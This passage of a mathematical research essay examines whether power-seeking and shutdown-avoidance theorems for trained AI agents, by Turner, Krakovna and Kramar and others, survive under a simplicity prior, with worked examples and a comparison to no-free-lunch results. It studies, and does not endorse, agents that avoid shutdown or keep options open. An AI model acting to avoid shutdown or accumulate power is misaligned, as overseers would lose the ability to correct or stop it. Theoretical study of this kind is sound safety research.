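The same thing happens when the first action leaves the agent some control. In another version of Turner's example, flipping the first pixel restricts the agent to the first two pixels from then on, leaving 2^49 sequences. About 1.8 × 10^181 separate copies of this set fit into the 10^196 sequences on the other side (Turner rounds the figure to 10^182). Specifying which copy to use takes log₂(1.8 × 10^181), or about 602 bits, which again cancels the number of copies.

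Turner also used such counts to compare kinds of goals. For a four-pixel image, he found a guaranteed share of about 10^29/(10^29 + 1) for utility functions over sequences, but 16/17 for reward functions over states, because an agent that maximises average reward cares only about the final image. He concluded that a random utility function over sequences might be far more dangerous than a random reward function. Under a simplicity prior, the permutations don't support that comparison. Naming a partner takes 98 bits in the larger family and 4 in the smaller, which offsets the difference in their number, so the guarantee is the same for both once the partners are added up.

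### The most that this method can guarantee

Some permutations have much shorter descriptions than others, so a better way of naming them might seem to rescue the majority. Take N permutations φ₁, …, φ_N that each turn every NPS reward function into a PS one, and suppose that no two of them ever produce the same PS function, as is the case with separate copies. Their transfer bounds then add up to

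P(PS) ≥ Σ 2^−(K(φᵢ)+c) · P(NPS) = 2^−c · P(NPS) · Σ 2^−K(φᵢ),

with both sums running over i from 1 to N.

The shortest programs for the φᵢ are all different, and none is a prefix of another, so by the Kraft inequality Σ 2^−K(φᵢ) is at most 1. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, treat this inequality as the basic link between codes and probabilities. A code can shorten some codewords only by lengthening others, just as a distribution can make some outcomes more likely only by making others less likely.

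The right-hand side is thus at most 2^−c · P(NPS), however large N is, so the guaranteed share of PS is at most 1/(1 + 2^c). Since c is the length of an instruction, it can't be negative, so this share is at most one half. Adding up permutations therefore can't recover the n/(n+1) share from the orbit count.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) notes that feeding random coin flips to a universal prefix machine and recording its output gives an equivalent definition of a simplicity prior. Suppose the flips have produced a program for R and the instruction to permute it. The next flips may select a permutation, but the probabilities of all the permutations, given the earlier flips, add up to at most 1. So "R, followed by some permutation" can't be more probable than R.

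The same limit holds when the machine receives the environment M as input. A search program of fixed length can then find the first suitable permutation, but finding the kth also requires a description of k, and the weights 2^−K(k) again sum to at most 1.

### Partners with short descriptions of their own

This method can prove at most an even split. The true probability of PS can be far higher, because φ·R may have a much shorter description than "R, then φ". In the candy example, if all six rows take 12 bits each, waiting has two thirds of the probability, which is more than any sum of transfer bounds could guarantee.

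An explicit code shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 end states, numbered from 1, and the only goals are "reach end state j" for each j. One state is shutdown, and the agent can reach any of the others by not shutting down. NPS then has one member, PS has 1,048,574, and all of them belong to the same orbit.

The Elias gamma code, a standard code for whole numbers, writes j in binary and puts one zero in front for every digit after the first. The code for 1 is 1, and the code for 5 (101 in binary) is 00101. The number of zeros tells a decoder how many digits to read, so no code word is the beginning of another. The code for j has 2·⌊log₂ j⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, so the goal of reaching j gets a weight of 2^−(2·⌊log₂ j⌋+1). The weights add up to 1 − 2^−20, so they are very nearly probabilities without rescaling.

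| Label of the shutdown state | Code length in bits | Probability of the shutdown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 50% |
| 2 or 3 | 3 | about 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 19 | about 2 in a million |
| 2,000 | 21 | about 0.5 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 39 | about 2 in a trillion |

Counting gives the shutdown goal a probability of about one in a million in every row. This is too low by a factor of about 500,000 if shutdown has label 1, right to within a factor of two if it has label 1,000, and far too high if it has label 1,000,000.

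Shutdown's probability, averaged over all labels it could have, is exactly its counting share, because the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. But label 1 contributes about half of that average, and for about 99.9% of the labels, shutdown gets less than its counting share. Most relabelled versions of this prior therefore favour keeping options open even more strongly than the count does. That matters little if shutdown is likely to have one of the few other labels, and a programmer who numbers the states might well put shutdown first.

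With label 1,000, the true odds are about 524,000 to 1 in favour of keeping options open, but adding up permutations guarantees even odds at best. The guarantee is weaker because the method describes the goal of reaching state 1 as "reach state 1,000, with 1,000 and 1 swapped", which takes more than 19 bits, while the code describes the same goal directly in one bit.

A general inequality covers both the orbit count and Ofer's objection to it. If an NPS goal has N rivals in PS, and each takes at most d more bits to describe, the rivals together have at least N · 2^−d times its probability. The count is therefore a good guide when the rivals are no more complex than the NPS goal, because d is then 0 and the odds in their favor are at least N to 1. But permuting the goal guarantees only that d is at most about log₂ N, and at that value 2^−d cancels the factor N.

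That condition is demanding when N is large. Shen (2015) points out in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that fewer than 2^n objects can have descriptions shorter than n bits. So a million goals can't all be simple. If they are all as simple as the shutdown goal, the shutdown goal must take about 20 bits or more to describe.

In the pixel example, the corresponding figure is about 651 bits, and the goal of dying may need far fewer. If the image freezes when the agent dies, a program can reward death by checking that nothing changes after the first flip. Suppose this takes 30 bits, and the instruction to reward whichever sequence the next 651 bits specify takes 40. The goals that each reward one such sequence then have a combined weight of about 2^−40, about a thousandth of the weight of the goal of dying. A longer episode adds more sequences but also makes each one longer to specify, so the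 comparison hardly changes.

PS also has simple members in this example. An agent could have the goal of flipping the second pixel at every step, or of flipping pixels 2 to 51 in order, one at each step. If a thousand such goals take 30 bits each, they outweigh the goal of freezing the image by about a thousand to one. The result depends on how many rival goals have descriptions about as short as the shutdown goal's, and the figure of 10^196 is almost no help in estimating that number.

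### How the choice of machine affects the odds

No argument that holds for every universal machine can settle how many simple rivals there are. A short online post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, proves a similar result about the probability that training produces an agent with a catastrophic value function, given that the function satisfies some condition that training enforces. If at least one catastrophic function satisfies the condition, the choice of machine can make this probability arbitrarily close to 1. If some harmless function satisfies it too, the choice of machine can also make the probability arbitrarily close to 0.

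The construction generalises the one-bit instruction for candy. For example, a machine could read up to ten bits, print one chosen function as soon as it reads a 1, and behave like an ordinary universal machine only if all ten bits are zeros. The chosen function then has a probability of at least 1,023/1,024, so if it is in NPS, PS has less than a thousandth of the total probability.

The transfer bound still holds on this machine because c is ten bits larger. Every ordinary program now needs ten zeros in front, including the one that permutes the chosen function. A constant that "depends only on the machine" can therefore hide an arbitrarily strong built-in preference for one action. The post recommends choosing a machine that matches the biases of an actual training process, and adds that this is "easier said than done".

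### Turner's appeal to half of all permutations

In his correction, Turner suggested one way his conclusion could still hold. He wrote that at least half of the permutations of any NPS reward function should give a PS one, and "they surely can't all be high-complexity permutations!"

Simple permutations are so rare that even a large number of permutations leading to PS may not include any simple ones. An environment with 20 states has 20! permutations, or about 2^61. Fewer than 2^21 bit strings have 20 bits or fewer, so fewer than 2^21 of the permutations, less than one in a trillion, have descriptions that short. All of these simple permutations could be in the half that doesn't lead to PS, and the other half would still contain about 2^60 permutations.

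Most permutations are close to the maximum complexity. A lemma in *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort*, a paper about a sorting algorithm, states that for any finite set A with |A| elements and any positive whole number b, at least a fraction 1 − 2^−b of the elements have a complexity above ⌊log₂ |A|⌋ − b. With b = 10, more than 99.9% of the permutations of 20 states need more than 51 bits. The lemma also holds when the program gets some fixed information as input, so most permutations would still be this complex even with a full description of the environment.

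In the original post, Turner proposed adding one term to the probability of PS for each permutation. This can also count the same reward function many times. If R gives 1 to one of 20 states and 0 to the rest, permuting the states yields only 20 distinct reward functions, and about 1.2 × 10^17 permutations produce each one.

Turner may still be right that some simple permutation works. If R gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to every other state, the permutation that moves each reward to the next label takes very few bits to describe, and the resulting reward function is in PS if the next label belongs to another reachable end state. But the evidence for this comes from looking at the labels. Once someone has found such a permutation, the ordinary transfer bound applies to it, however many others there are.

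### A random shuffle in place of a chosen permutation

We can use the complex permutations without finding a simple one among them. A universal prior gives every object at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any simpler method of choosing would give it. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the goal's label is chosen with the Elias gamma code or as an ordinary 20-bit number. If shutdown has label 1,000,000, its probability rises from about 2 in a trillion under the Elias gamma code alone to about half its counting share, while if it has label 1, its probability falls from about 50% to about 25%. The coin flip adds one bit and ensures that every goal gets at least half its counting share.

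A universal machine contains every such alternative, each with a fixed number of extra bits. *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states the general theorem for the universal prior M, where M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed with fair coin flips prints an output that starts with x. For every ρ in a broad class that includes all computable probability distributions,

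M(x) ≥ 2^−K(ρ) · ρ(x), up to a constant factor.

The factor 2^−K(ρ) is the probability that the coin flips produce the shortest program for ρ. A simplicity prior over finite reward tables satisfies the same inequality.

Let ρ be the uniform distribution on the orbit of some reward function R. We can describe ρ by a program for R followed by a fixed instruction to list the orbit and pick a member at random, so K(ρ) is at most K(R) plus a constant. If a fraction q of the orbit lies in PS, that part of the orbit has total weight at least q · 2^−(K(R)+c₁), where c₁ depends only on the machine.

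The orbit count enters this bound as q but has little effect on it. A majority of 10^196 to 1 makes q nearly 1, and a bare majority with no ties makes it just over 1/2, so the larger majority improves the bound by less than a factor of two. Describing the uniform distribution takes K(R) bits to specify which orbit to shuffle, which reduces the guarantee to about the weight of R alone.

The same idea gives a bound on PS as a whole. Take the version of the prior that adds up the weights of all programs for a reward function. Put a fixed shuffling instruction in front of any program for an NPS reward function, and after it put a number between 1 and n! that says which permutation to apply. The number takes log₂ n! bits, rounded up. A fraction q of the n! permutations lead to PS, so the programs that use them have about q times the weight of the original program, apart from the constant. Different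 original programs and different permutations always give different combined programs, so no program counts twice. Therefore

P(PS) ≥ 2^−c₂ · q · P(NPS),

where q is now the smallest PS share in any orbit that contains an NPS member, and c₂ again depends only on the machine. With the prior that counts only shortest programs, the same result holds with a different constant.

The shuffling program doesn't use the environment, so c₂ doesn't include the environment's description, and Ofer's objection to the search program doesn't apply. To this extent Turner was right to expect the number of permutations to help. The permutations help collectively, even if each one is complex. Their help stops at an even split, as Ofer's argument requires.

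If c₂ is 11 and q is 1/2, the guaranteed share of PS is 1/4,097, whether the environment has 20 states or 1,000. Naming an arbitrary involution of 1,000 states guaranteed a share of only about 10^−1296. The bound that uses q doesn't need a suitable involution, because only the share of each orbit that lies in PS matters. In the choice between certain candy and two coin flips, no exact match exists, but 56 of the 120 arrangements of the five rewards favoured waiting, so q is 56/120 for that orbit.

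Ties can make q small. Suppose only three of 1,000 states are end states, one of them shutdown, and R gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else. Under average reward, a random shuffle puts the 1 on one of the other two end states with probability 2/1,000, and nearly all the other shuffles leave the agent indifferent. Such a small q lowers the bound by about 9 bits, still less than the roughly 20 bits needed to specify two states to swap.

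Exchanging the roles of PS and NPS gives a lower bound for NPS, which depends strongly on the size of the majority. In the example with 1,048,575 end states, shutdown is the goal in only one version out of about a million, so a random shuffle seldom leads to it. If c₂ is 11, the odds in favour of keeping options open are between about 1 to 2,000 and about 2 billion to 1. Counting the versions gives odds of about a million to one. A larger majority would raise the upper limit in proportion and leave the lower one almost unchanged. The position of the odds within this range depends on how many bits it takes to single out the shutdown state.

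The lower limit relies on goals that look like noise. With 1,000 states, the program for a typical shuffled goal is about 8,500 bits longer than the program for the original. Each such goal therefore has almost no probability, and the total is appreciable only because there can be as many as 4 × 10^2567 of them. Anyone confident that no designer or training process would produce a patternless table of rewards can't use this limit, and needs a permutation that turns one plausible goal into another.

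## Whether realistic sets of goals are closed under simple permutations

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable agents explicitly requires that permuting one possible goal gives another. They start with a set Θ of parameters that could determine an agent's behaviour, which may be reward functions, lists of weights or single numbers. The theorem counts only the members of an orbit that lie in Θ, so someone who considers most goals impossible can leave those goals out.

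### The closure condition

As before, let A be the set of options after the option-closing action and B the set after the other. A decision rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every orbit has n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions. For every parameter θ in the orbit and in Θ that makes the agent more likely to choose from A than from B:

- each φᵢ·θ makes the agent more likely to choose from B than from A;
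- each φᵢ·θ is still in Θ;
- different permutations never give the same parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit.

Under these conditions, in every orbit, at least n times as many members of Θ favour B as favour A. Each φᵢ maps the members that favour A to an equally large group that favours B. The second condition keeps these groups inside Θ, and the third keeps them from overlapping.

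The agent doesn't have to be optimal or even have a utility function. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a rule that chooses A if given the number 1 and B if given any whole number from 2 to 6. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the choice, so the numbers that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A five to one. If only 1 and 2 were possible, only one of these swaps would stay in Θ, and one number would lead to each choice. If only 1 were possible, the agent would always choose A.

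Closure under permutation also matters in optimisation theory, but Turner and Tadepalli require only a limited form of it. Θ must contain the chosen permuted versions of its goals that favour A, but need not contain any others. Adding goals that favour A to Θ can therefore make the condition harder to meet, but adding goals that favour B cannot.

Turner gives a contrived example where the condition fails. Suppose the agent sees a green pixel whenever it has sought power, and its utility function is known to give 0 to any history with a green pixel. Even a permutation with a short description produces a function outside Θ if it moves a positive utility to one of those histories.

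### A limit on description length

Suppose Θ is the set of reward functions R that take at most L bits to describe, so K(R) ≤ L. With k = K(φ) + c as before, the permutation inequality guarantees only that φ·R takes at most L + k bits. If R is within k bits of the limit, φ·R may therefore fall outside Θ.

Most of the set lies that close to the limit. The number of available descriptions doubles with each additional bit, so about half the members of Θ need the full L bits, about a quarter need L − 1, and so on. With k = 3, only about an eighth of the members are simple enough for the inequality to keep their partners inside. With k = 10 it is about one in a thousand. Writing Θ_L for the set with limit L,

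|PS ∩ Θ_L| ≥ |NPS ∩ Θ_(L−k)| ≈ 2^−k · |NPS ∩ Θ_L|.

Replacing the simplicity prior with a strict limit and equal weights below it does not raise the guaranteed share of PS, which is still about 1/(1 + 2^k).

In the candy example, a small change in the limit can reverse which option most rows favour. If the two rows that favour shutdown take 10 bits each and the four that favour waiting take 13, a limit of 12 bits includes only the shutdown rows. Raising the limit by one bit includes all six, so most then favour waiting.

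Adding φ·R for every R already in the set closes it artificially. Since φ is an involution, this at most doubles the set, and orbit majority then holds. But with a limit of 12 bits and the swap of candy and chocolate, this adds two of the 13-bit rows and not the other two, which are just as simple. The resulting even split comes from the choice of swap and is little evidence of which goals are simple.

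A limit on program length also gives a closed set if it is high enough to admit every reward function. With 20 states and rewards of 0 or 1, there are 2^20 reward functions, and a program of 20 bits plus a constant can print any of them. If the limit is above that length, simplicity doesn't affect the count.

### Goals built from features

Turner finds most permuted versions of a realistic objective implausible, because they give some states high rewards and others low ones without any simple rule. Designers usually reward things they can observe, such as the dots that Pac-Man eats or a touchdown in a football game. A common form is a weighted sum of features,

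R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + … + α_m f_m(s),

where fⱼ(s) measures feature j in state s and αⱼ is its weight. Reordering the weights gives another reward function of the same form. If all weights are possible, the set is closed under permutations of the features, even when permuting individual states would lead out of it.

Turner illustrates this with a small gridworld that has two end states on the left and three on the right. The reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on. Going left gives access to a triangle, and going right gives access to a circle and a star. If the three shapes have reward weights of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, the triangle has the highest weight in two of the six orders, so the agent goes right in the other four.

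Features strengthen the majority here, guaranteeing two thirds for the shapes. The theorem for rewards on individual states guarantees only one half, because a set of three end states contains only one whole copy of a set of two. But features can also weaken the majority. Turner notes that if they record only whether the agent is alive or dead, the split is about even, although counting rewards on individual states might favour survival by a thousand to one.

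Permutations of features also have short descriptions. Three features have 3! = 6 permutations, so specifying one takes about 2.6 bits. Ten features have 3,628,800, so specifying one takes about 22 bits. The proof needs only a swap of two features, which takes about 1.6 bits to specify with three features and 5.5 with ten. This guarantees PS a share of at least 1/4 with three features and 1/46 with ten, before accounting for the machine's constant. These figures don't grow with the number of states, while those for permutations of states do.

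Moving weight from one feature to another is a simple change only if the machine already has both features. A program that rewards a bright screen may contain no code for recognising stars, so moving the weight from brightness to stars would add the full length of that code. If the agent has already learned to recognise both, the swap adds only the few bits needed to name them.

Turner and Tadepalli analyze a larger case, the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets it holds at the end. It can finish with a key or nothing if it stays in the first room, and with just a sword, just a torch or just an amulet if it leaves. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives a threefold majority, so when the weights are positive, leaving is at least as good as staying in three quarters of each orbit.

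If the reward could instead depend separately on every final screen, the majority of goals that favor leaving would be far larger, because the agent can produce many more screens outside the room than inside it. But naming one of those screens would also take many more bits, whereas naming a swap among four items takes only 2.6. If the four items have equally short names on the machine, the goals that reward a single item have equal weight under a simplicity prior, and the three-quarters share holds exactly for them.

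Turner and Tadepalli exclude the case where all the weights are zero. An optimal agent with no rewards is indifferent, but an agent trained without any reward signal tends to stay in the first room. Permuting four zeros changes nothing, so no permutation can turn this goal into one that makes the agent leave. The all-zero goal also has one of the shortest descriptions of any goal, so a simplicity prior can give this single excluded point an appreciable share of the probability.

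Sometimes the condition holds trivially. Turner considers an agent trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II to maximise a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, he expects good training to produce an agent that gathers that resource and so stays alive. No goal with a positive weight favours dying, so there are no permuted versions to check. If all the weights are zero or negative, he expects no real tendency to seek power. The prediction therefore depends on how likely a positive weight is, which can't be worked out from permutations.

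### Features that do not match the environment

A feature permutation is useful only if it preserves what the agent can reach. According to Turner, it is sufficient that swapping two states and then reading off the features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping their labels. In the shape world, for example, moving the agent from the triangle to the star has the same effect as relabelling "triangle" as "star".

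In another of Turner's gridworlds, the features are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to the end state (−1, −1) and going right leads to (1, 1). If the weights on the two coordinates are a and b, the left end state is worth −(a + b) and the right one a + b, so swapping a and b changes neither value. With weights 2 and 1, in either order, the agent goes right, and with −2 and −1 it goes left. Within each orbit, the agent therefore either always prefers the same direction or is always indifferent, and in some orbits it always prefers left.

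Reversing the signs of both weights exchanges left and right and adds only a few bits to the goal's description. If negative weights are possible, a simplicity prior therefore gives the two directions similar probabilities, up to a constant factor that depends on the machine. If designers use only positive weights, the agent always goes right, regardless of the symmetry between the features.

### Goals compatible with training

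*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) uses training to decide which goals belong in Θ. It divides the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. A reward function is training-compatible if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward. In the video game where the coin always lay at the end of the level, rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level are both training-compatible.

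Their example puts the trained agent in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down by moving it with certainty to a terminal state, also never visited. The agent receives the terminal state's reward only once, while it can return to some other states repeatedly. In Turner and colleagues' model, by contrast, an agent that shuts down keeps collecting the shutdown reward.

Let r_term be the reward for shutdown and r_rec the reward of a state the agent can keep returning to. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to that state under a policy that reaches it and keeps returning. All rewards are non-negative, so if the agent strictly prefers shutdown, then r_term > V · r_rec. If V > 1, then r_term > r_rec. Swapping the two rewards makes returning worth at least V · r_term, which is more than r_rec, the new reward for shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown.

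With n such states there are n swaps, and each puts the high reward in a different state. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals.

The number n depends on the discount rate. If the agent needs t steps to reach a state and can then stay there, V is γ^(t−1)/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5, V is above 1 only for states one step away. At γ = 0.9, it is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away, and at γ = 0.99, for states up to 459 steps away.

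The assumption that rewards are non-negative also matters. If every state the agent can reach has reward −1, the agent shuts down, because shutting down gives a total reward of −1 and carrying on gives a lower total. Permuting the states doesn't change this goal, since all the rewards are equal. If every state has reward 1, the agent carries on. Both goals have very short descriptions, so ruling out negative rewards removes a goal to which a simplicity prior would assign substantial probability.

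Goals must also stay inside the training-compatible set after a swap. Krakovna and Kramar argue that they do, because changing the rewards of unvisited states doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training. This is enough if the agent could not have reached those states from the visited ones. Otherwise, a swap can make the agent's behaviour in training suboptimal.

Suppose that in training the agent always turned left at a fork, towards a state with a reward of 1 per step, and never entered the room on the right. A goal that assigns a reward of 5 to shutdown and 0 to the room fits this behaviour, as long as the agent couldn't reach shutdown from the fork. Swapping the two rewards gives the room a reward of 5 per step, so turning left is no longer optimal and the resulting goal is not training-compatible. The theorem assumes that no path leads from the new state back to the visited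 ones, but it allows paths from the visited states to the new one.

When the set is closed, training doesn't weaken the transfer bound. R and φ·R then fit the training behaviour equally well, so conditioning on that behaviour leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Adding up over the training-compatible members of NPS gives

P(PS | training) ≥ 2^−k · P(NPS | training).

But the share of n/(n+1) requires equal weights. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) singles out the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs optimally in training. With infinitely many such functions, it is unclear what "equally likely" means, and the paper suggests bounding the rewards and rounding them so that only finitely many functions remain. A simplicity prior still weights these functions unequally. With nine suitable states, counting the functions equally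 guarantees a share of 90%, while the bound under a simplicity prior guarantees only 1/(1 + 2^k).

Thorstad expects many of his remarks about Turner and colleagues' model to apply to later theorems that extend it, including Krakovna and Kramar's. Krakovna and Kramar partly address his complaint that the original model leaves out how an agent gets its values, since they let training exclude some goals. For the rest, they assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those that remain, which is one of the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

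### Goals that depend on the whole history

Tarsney objects that the power-seeking theorems in reinforcement learning make fairly specific assumptions about an agent's final goals, in particular that it maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards from separate time steps. Turner found that dropping such restrictions can eliminate the tendency to seek power. His example is a utility function over action-observation histories, which are complete records of what the agent did and saw.

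Suppose an agent can die or survive at the first step and press left or right at the second. If it has died, the button doesn't affect what it observes. Dying therefore leads to one possible sequence of observations and surviving leads to two, so surviving is better in two thirds of the ways to assign three different utilities to these sequences. If histories also include the agent's actions, dying and surviving each lead to two possible histories. Of the 24 ways to assign the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 to these histories, 12 favour dying and 12 favour surviving.

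The same happens in Turner's pixel example. With 10,000 actions at each step, 10^196 action sequences follow each first action, whether or not the agent is dead. In any deterministic environment with the same number of actions at every step, a permutation can swap the histories that follow one action with those that follow another. The swap works equally well in both directions, so every orbit splits evenly between the two actions.

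The tendency returns when utility depends only on observations because this set of goals is closed under permutations of the three observation sequences, which gives the majority of two thirds. The set is not closed under exchanging the two histories in which the agent dies with the two in which it survives. The two death histories look the same, so they must have equal utility, and the exchange usually makes their utilities differ. A smaller set of goals can therefore show a stronger tendency than a larger one.

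Turner expected the conclusion about action-observation histories to hold under a simplicity prior, because for any action, some short utility function makes it optimal. In the pixel example, specifying the first action takes about 13 bits, so each first action is optimal with probability at least about one in 10,000, ignoring a constant factor that depends on the choice of machine.

That minimum is the same for dying and surviving, but their total probabilities could still be very different. Other short utility functions ignore the agent's actions and count, for example, the white pixels in the last image. An agent with this goal usually does better if it keeps control of the image. Exchanging the histories turns this function into one that favours dying, but the new function has to compute what the agent would have seen had it survived. Its program therefore needs a description of the environment,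 so Ofer's objection to the search program applies here too. A simplicity prior could create a tendency to survive that the orbit count doesn't show.

Adding a log of past actions to the state has a similar effect on rewards over states, since most reward functions then favour no particular action. Ofer, who proposed the example, thought it made no sense for such a small addition to make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner replied that the old reward functions, which ignore the log, keep their tendency in the new environment. They are a very special subset of the new reward functions.

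With five world states and a log of ten two-way choices, there are 5,120 combined states. If rewards are 0 or 1, there are 2^5,120 reward functions on these states, and only 32 of them ignore the log. A simplicity prior gives these 32 far more weight than their share of the count. An instruction to ignore the log takes a fixed number of bits however long the log is, so these functions keep at least a fixed fraction of the weight they had before the log was added. To that extent the prior supports Ofer, since adding a log can't make the old goals negligible.

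Turner had pointed out that simple reward functions can also use the log. He thought that rewarding a given sequence of actions would be harder without a log, and challenged Ofer to find a state-based reward that makes Pac-Man start by circling the level counterclockwise. Ofer answered that a log needn't be a separate part of the state. A security camera recording could serve the same purpose, and in a deterministic, reversible environment, the present state usually determines every past action.

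Turner objected to the camera because a dead agent can no longer affect the recording, whereas the log continues to register its choices. Ofer suggested imagining the agent shut in a box instead of dead, able to act but not to affect anything outside. He also granted that a given sequence of actions is easier to reward when the past is easier to compute from the state. A program can read an explicit log directly, but to recover the same actions from the positions of atoms, it may have to contain the laws of physics and run them in reverse.

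## The same question in optimisation: no-free-lunch theorems

Researchers in optimisation had a very similar dispute about two decades earlier. A search method looks for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function by trying one point after another. No-free-lunch theorems show that all search methods do equally well on average if every function gets equal weight. Critics replied that the functions people want to optimise have short descriptions, and some of them worked out what happens when simpler functions get more weight.

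### Why all methods have the same average

Let X be a finite set of points and Y a finite set of numbers. An objective function f assigns a number in Y to each point in X, just as a reward function assigns a number to each state. A search method evaluates f at one point at a time, chooses each new point based on the earlier points and their values, and never repeats a point. Its score can be any function of the sequence of values it finds, such as the number of evaluations it needs to reach the highest value.

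Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed that any advantage one method has over another on one class of functions is offset by its disadvantage on the rest. On average over all functions from X to Y, a method that always moves downhill reaches the highest peak as quickly as one that always moves uphill.

Jansen's *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics* (2012) gives a short proof for methods that don't use randomness. Such a method produces a different sequence of values on every function, because it visits the same points on any two functions until their values differ. There are as many possible sequences as functions, so each method produces every sequence exactly once. Any two methods therefore produce the same sequences, though not necessarily on the same functions, and have the same average performance. A randomised method is a weighted mixture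 of non-random methods, so it has the same average.

Suppose the rewards 3, 2 and 1 are assigned to candy, chocolate and hug in an unknown order. One method checks candy, then chocolate, then hug, and another checks chocolate, then hug, then candy. Averaged over the six possible arrangements, both methods need two checks to find the 3. But the second method finds it one check sooner in four of the arrangements, while the first finds it two checks sooner in the remaining two.

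Two search methods can have the same average performance without winning on the same number of functions. Wolpert and Macready wrote in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* that if one method beats another on some functions, it loses on "exactly as many" others, but they called this a loose way of speaking. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) adds the missing condition that each win or loss is weighted by its size.

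### Closure under permutation

In practice, nobody optimises all possible functions. Jansen considers the functions that assign one of 256 values to each 40-bit string. He estimates that Java programs with up to a gigabyte of source code can compute fewer than one in 10^(2 × 10^12) of them.

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that when all functions in a smaller set F are equally likely, every method has the same average on every performance measure if and only if F is closed under permutation. A closed set contains every permuted version of each of its members. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) illustrates this with functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points. The four functions with a single 1 form a closed set. Adding one function with two 1s breaks the closure, because the other five functions with two 1s are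 missing.

Igel and Toussaint then allow unequal weights. All methods have the same average as each other on every measure if and only if the weights are constant on each orbit, though weights may differ between orbits. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose f is more probable than its permuted version σf. One method visits the points in the order x₁, …, xₙ, and another in the order σ(x₁), …, σ(xₙ). The first finds the sequence f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) only if the unknown function is f, and the second finds it only if the function is σf. If the score is 1 for this sequence and 0 for any other, the first method has the higher average.

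Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, restates the condition in terms of learning. Equal averages require every untried point to have the same chance of having any given value, whatever values a method has already seen. In Streeter's example of genetic algorithms, which search by varying and recombining strings called chromosomes, one would have to assume that two chromosomes with 98% of their material in common are no more likely to have similar values than two with 2% in common.

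*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* stresses that a non-uniform distribution doesn't necessarily break the condition. Even if it does, a searcher can benefit only by knowing which points the distribution favours. Averaging any distribution over all relabellings of the points makes it constant on orbits again, so a searcher who has no idea how the points are labelled gains nothing from knowing that the distribution is skewed.

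Closed sets are rare. In the four-point example, the 16 functions fall into five orbits, and a closed set must consist of whole orbits, so only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint show that this fraction falls extremely fast as X grows. This alone proves little about practical problems, since nobody draws a set of problems at random.

Their better argument is that most real search spaces have a notion of neighbouring points, and that the functions of interest satisfy some condition on neighbours, such as the highest value never lying next to the lowest. Some permutation of any non-constant function puts those two values side by side, so a set of functions that all meet this condition can't be closed under permutation. Researchers are still studying how the theorem relates to tests of real methods. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations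 in Permutation-Based Optimization*, asks when averages over a closed set stop matching benchmark results.

### Functions with short descriptions

A set of simple functions can still be closed under permutation. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* quotes Schumacher, Vose and Whitley's conclusion that no-free-lunch results are independent of whether the set of functions is compressible. The standard example is the set of needle-in-a-haystack functions, which have the value 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. Each takes only about log₂ |X| bits to describe, but together they form a closed set, so every method needs (|X| + 1)/2 tries on average to find the needle.

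Streeter considers a different set: all functions with a program of at most k bits. Suppose the set includes a function h with G distinct permuted versions. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) programs of at most k bits, so if G is at least 2^(k+1), the set must be missing some version of h and isn't closed under permutation.

For h, Streeter uses the remainder when a point's number is divided by the number of possible values. This function has a short program, which he puts at tens of bytes, and an enormous number of permuted versions. If points are 256-bit strings and values have 8 bits, his theorem rules out equal averages for every limit from the length of that program up to about 9.26 × 10^77 bits. Any limit set by a real computer's memory falls well within this range.

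The same argument applies to reward functions. If 1,000 states all have different rewards, there are 1,000! permuted versions, or about 2^8,529. A limit on program length that is high enough to include the simplest version, but no higher than 8,528 bits, includes some versions and excludes others, so the resulting set isn't closed under permutation. The power-seeking theorems can still apply to such a set, since they don't require full closure.

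A simplicity prior similarly breaks the condition on weights. If h has a program of k bits, its weight is at least 2^−k. If all G versions had the same weight, their total would be at least G · 2^−k. When k is less than log₂ G, that total exceeds 1, the most the weights can sum to, so the weights can't all be equal. Streeter concludes that some methods must do better than others on some performance measure. He acknowledges that this doesn't show that any method beats random search, or that anyone would use the measure. Igel and Toussaint call such a result a possible "Free Appetizer" instead of a free lunch.

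### How much advantage a simplicity prior gives

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* answers part of this for a measure people do use, the number of tries needed to find the maximum. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter give each function a weight proportional to 2^−K(f | X, Y), so the description of the search space doesn't count towards a function's complexity. They prove that under this weighting some methods need fewer tries on average than others, provided the search space is larger than a threshold that depends only on the reference machine.

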